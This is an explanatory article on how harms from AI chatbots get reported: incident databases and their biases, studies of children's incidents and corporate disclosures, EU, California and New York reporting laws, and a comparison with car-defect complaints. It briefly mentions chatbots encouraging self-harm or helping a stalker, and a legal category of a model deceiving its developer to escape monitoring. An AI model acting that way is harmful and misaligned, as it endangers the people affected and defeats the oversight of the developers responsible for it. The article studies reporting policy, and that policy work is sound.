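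A company has a clearer way to give its side than the person harmed. The AI Incident Database's *Defining an “AI Incident Response”* invites developers and deployers listed in an entry to explain what happened and what they have done about it. The 2026 guide defines a response more broadly, as a concrete action that anyone, including a harmed party, takes because of the incident. A victim's lawsuit would fit that definition, but an objection to an entry's wording probably wouldn't.

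### Which cases reach the news?

Doe's report to OpenAI became a public incident only because she sued. A victim whose report solves the problem has little reason to sue, so the databases over-represent reports that companies handled badly and victims who found a lawyer.

Deaths also receive more attention than harassment. The OECD's *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Contributed to Alabama Woman's Suicide* (2026) is another entry that began with a lawsuit, this time by the dead woman's family. Bloomberg Government described Doe's complaint as part of a cluster of cases about ChatGPT and violence, and reporters already covering a cluster will notice the next lawsuit more easily. They won't hear about a woman who is harassed, changes her phone number and tells nobody.

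Atherton and McGregor warn that the AI Incident Database probably over-represents wealthy countries, prominent companies, spectacular events and cases reported in English. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorted reports into 14 themes, including child safety and synthetic media, and found that some themes took up a growing share of coverage while others declined or came and went. If there were fewer entries about stalking next year, the reason could be fewer victims or only less media interest in the subject.

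Even a well-covered case can remain uncertain. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2025) reviewed more than 750 incidents and concluded that editors can't avoid uncertainty about matters such as the cause and extent of harm. Editors can't establish what a chatbot said when an entry rests on a complaint by lawyers who had not seen the chat logs, as the entry on Doe's case did.

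### What researchers can learn from the entries

Skewed records can still show how a harm happens. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines 1,331 incidents involving children. In one of them, students in the Spanish town of Almendralejo used a "nudification" app on ordinary photographs of their female classmates and shared the results. The girls had never used the app, so no safeguard that depends on who the user is could have protected them. The paper concludes that such tools need restrictions on whom they can depict and a check that the person shown has consented.

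Across the 1,331 incidents, the most common harms were psychological or involved children's dignity and how they were depicted. These harms occurred more often with misuse, weak governance or a poor choice of setting than with a defect in the model. Jiao and colleagues treat this finding as provisional because, before resolving their differences, the two researchers who independently coded each incident had agreed only moderately on what had failed.

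The OECD monitor supplied 1,143 of the incidents, or 86%, so the study depends heavily on what the monitor's software selects. For 112 incidents, the available reports had too little detail to classify the harm to the individual child.

Companies rarely acknowledge incidents to their investors. Allmendinger and colleagues collected 9,001 incidents from the OECD monitor, the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC. They kept the 1,901 that involved a company with US securities filings from both before and after the incident. Language models classified the incidents and the filings by the same 24 types of risk, and a human coder's classifications of a sample closely matched theirs.

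For half of the incidents, the company involved did not disclose that type of incident either before or after it happened. Only 23 incidents led a company to change its filing in a way that referred to the particular product, technology or harm. The category closest to stalking is probably fraud, scams and manipulation, where companies never disclosed the type of risk for 42% of incidents. In most of those, someone had misused the system, so the harm fell on the victim and rarely affected the company.

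OpenAI is missing from the 1,901 because the study covers only companies registered with the US securities regulator. It had more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet. The results therefore exclude Doe's case, and they could be quite different if the study included OpenAI.

Incident databases usually don't show whether a harm is becoming more common, because the number of entries depends on how often the harm happens, how many people are exposed to it, and how much of it reaches the news. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) proposes estimating harm and exposure separately and dividing harm by exposure. For example, if cases of stalking with a chatbot doubled from 50 to 100 in a year while chatbot use tripled, the rate per use would have fallen by a third.

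The framework has four main categories. A harm is "escalating" if exposure and the rate are both rising, and "mitigating" if exposure is rising while the rate falls, as in this example. It is "concentrating" if exposure is falling but the rate is rising, and "receding" if neither is rising. A harm is "unclassifiable" if the evidence is too weak to tell.

Mengesha and colleagues counted entries in the AI Incident Database about chatbots that encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicide and self-harm. They found two for 2024 and 12 for 2025. But the estimated number of cases behind those entries rose from two to between 10,014 and 110,025, because a few of the 2025 entries described large groups of users. Counting entries therefore gives a single death the same weight as a summary of many thousands of conversations.

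Stalking would probably be impossible to classify, because nobody knows how many people receive harassment that a chatbot helped to write. The number of people exposed is even harder to estimate, since it would include the ex-partners, colleagues and neighbours whom users write about.

Better forms would help with the first of these numbers. Sidhu and colleagues designed a template for reporting incidents to an outside body, with separate counts of the users and non-users affected. The sender can mark each count as known, estimated or unknown. They found that the European Commission's approach to reporting who was affected focuses narrowly on users, so a form that followed it would count Doe's stalker but might omit Doe.

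A non-user could submit the template as a "third party", but she would struggle to complete parts of it. It requires the model's name and version, which she can't tell from a PDF. It also defines the end of an incident as when the system returned to normal functioning. In a stalking case, the chatbot may have functioned normally throughout, and the incident ends for the victim when the man stops stalking her.

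### When must a company tell the authorities?

Mandatory reports avoid some of these problems because the company has the chats and knows which model produced them. But the laws that require these reports are narrow, and few would cover stalking.

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to report a "serious incident" to a national authority. An incident is serious if the system directly or indirectly leads to death, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, serious harm to health, property or the environment, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider has two days to report such a disruption, 10 days for a death and 15 days for anything else, according to Sidhu and colleagues.

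High-risk systems are those used for purposes such as hiring, policing or border control. A general chatbot used for ordinary conversation usually isn't one, so Article 73 probably wouldn't cover Doe's case or a killing by a chatbot user. The article will also have little effect for some time because, according to the National Law Review, a 2026 amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system.

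Article 55 of the Act is more promising. It requires the makers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply and sets deadlines of 10 days for a death and 15 days for serious harm to health, including mental health. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, and Meta declined. xAI signed the code's safety chapter, which contains the rules on incidents.

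If a woman in Lyon went through what Doe describes, including panic attacks and thoughts of suicide, the developer would have to decide whether this was serious harm to her health and whether its model had led to it, at least indirectly. If it answered yes to both, it would have 15 days to report. If the man killed her, the harm would be clear and the deadline would be 10 days. The developer could still argue that the killer alone was responsible, although the word "indirectly" makes that argument harder.

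A company can't report harm it hasn't heard of, so its reporting deadline may start when the victim contacts it. In Europe, she therefore has good reason to describe the effects on her health in her first message, with a doctor's letter if she has one. The code also expects companies to look for incidents in news stories, incident databases and reports from outsiders, so a public entry about one victim could prompt a company to look into another's case.

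The AI Office might then examine the model, but it has no duty to tell the woman in Lyon anything. Mengesha and colleagues point out that reports under Articles 55 and 73 go to different authorities, which don't have to combine or publish them.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers even less. A developer of the most advanced models must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. Sidhu and colleagues list four kinds:

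- theft of or tampering with a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, outside a test, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely

Under the law, a catastrophic risk must involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. The harm must also happen in one of several specified ways, such as a model helping somebody make a biological weapon. The Tumbler Ridge shooting, which killed or injured about 30 people, had too few victims to qualify. A single death can be enough if a developer loses control of its model, but not if a person kills someone after asking a chatbot for help.

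SB 53 also sets a 24-hour deadline for telling an appropriate authority about an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but only when the risk comes from a critical safety incident. The deadline does not apply when a user tells a chatbot that he will kill his ex-girlfriend on Friday.

Members of the public can also submit reports to the Office of Emergency Services, without an account or any connection to the company. But they can report only critical safety incidents, so Doe's report would not have qualified. The office must review reports from developers but can choose whether to review those from the public. From 2027 it is to publish an anonymised annual summary, from which a victim would learn nothing about her own report.

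New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in 2027, adopts California's definition of an incident and so excludes the same cases as California's law, but it gives companies only 72 hours to report. An earlier version would have covered incidents that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or caused a billion dollars of damage.

| Law | Must the company report stalking like Doe's? | Must it report one killing by a user? |
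|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Probably not, as a general chatbot is rarely high-risk | Probably not, for the same reason |
| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the code of practice | Perhaps, within 15 days, if her health suffers serious harm | Probably, within 10 days, if the model contributed |
| California, SB 53 | No | No |
| New York, RAISE Act, from 2027 | No | No |

These state laws are aimed at disasters, so it would be unfair to fault them for not protecting stalking victims. As of May 2026, Mengesha and colleagues knew of no other jurisdiction that required AI incident reports. In most of the world, a developer that learns its chatbot helped a man terrorise somebody has no duty under any AI incident law to tell the authorities.

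### What complaints about cars achieve

American drivers have had a better system for decades. Anyone can report a suspected defect to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which publishes complaints without the sender's name. Staff look for several complaints about the same model. They can then open an investigation, demand the manufacturer's records and, if necessary, order a recall.

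In August 2015 the agency began investigating Jeep Grand Cherokees after drivers complained that the cars rolled away when they thought they had shifted into park. By the following February it had linked the gearshift to 121 crashes and 30 injuries. In April 2016 the manufacturer recalled about 1.1 million vehicles worldwide. Two months later, before his car had been repaired, the actor Anton Yelchin died when his Jeep rolled down his driveway and crushed him.

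The complaints probably prevented many injuries, but they came too late to help him. They helped as much as they did because the agency could compare them and require the manufacturer to respond. Incident databases only allow reports to be compared. California's Office of Emergency Services is a public authority, but its definition of an incident excludes the complaints that would reveal a pattern of everyday harm.

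The case of Cruise, a robotaxi company, shows why an agency also needs evidence from someone other than the company. In October 2023, one of its cars in San Francisco hit a non-user, a pedestrian whom another car had already struck, and dragged her along the road. NHTSA's rules required Cruise to report the crash, but its first reports left out the dragging, and the company later paid a $1.5 million penalty for the omission. Allmendinger and colleagues note that Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its vehicles. They attribute this and similar changes at other companies to pressure from regulators, courts or the press, rather than to what the companies disclosed to investors.

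A similar scheme for chatbots might not need a new regulator. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) suggests that existing authorities could deal with many of the risks that harm reports reveal. If 40 people complained that the same chatbot had written fake psychological assessments of them, an agency could demand the developer's own figures, test the chatbot and require a fix.

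This would be harder for chatbots than for cars, for two reasons. Cars have identification numbers, but a cruel letter may not show which chatbot wrote it, so the agency would need to accept complaints that don't name a product. A recall also changes every car of a model, but changing a chatbot doesn't stop a person who was using it to harm someone, so the agency would have to pass any complaint describing a live threat to the police the same day.
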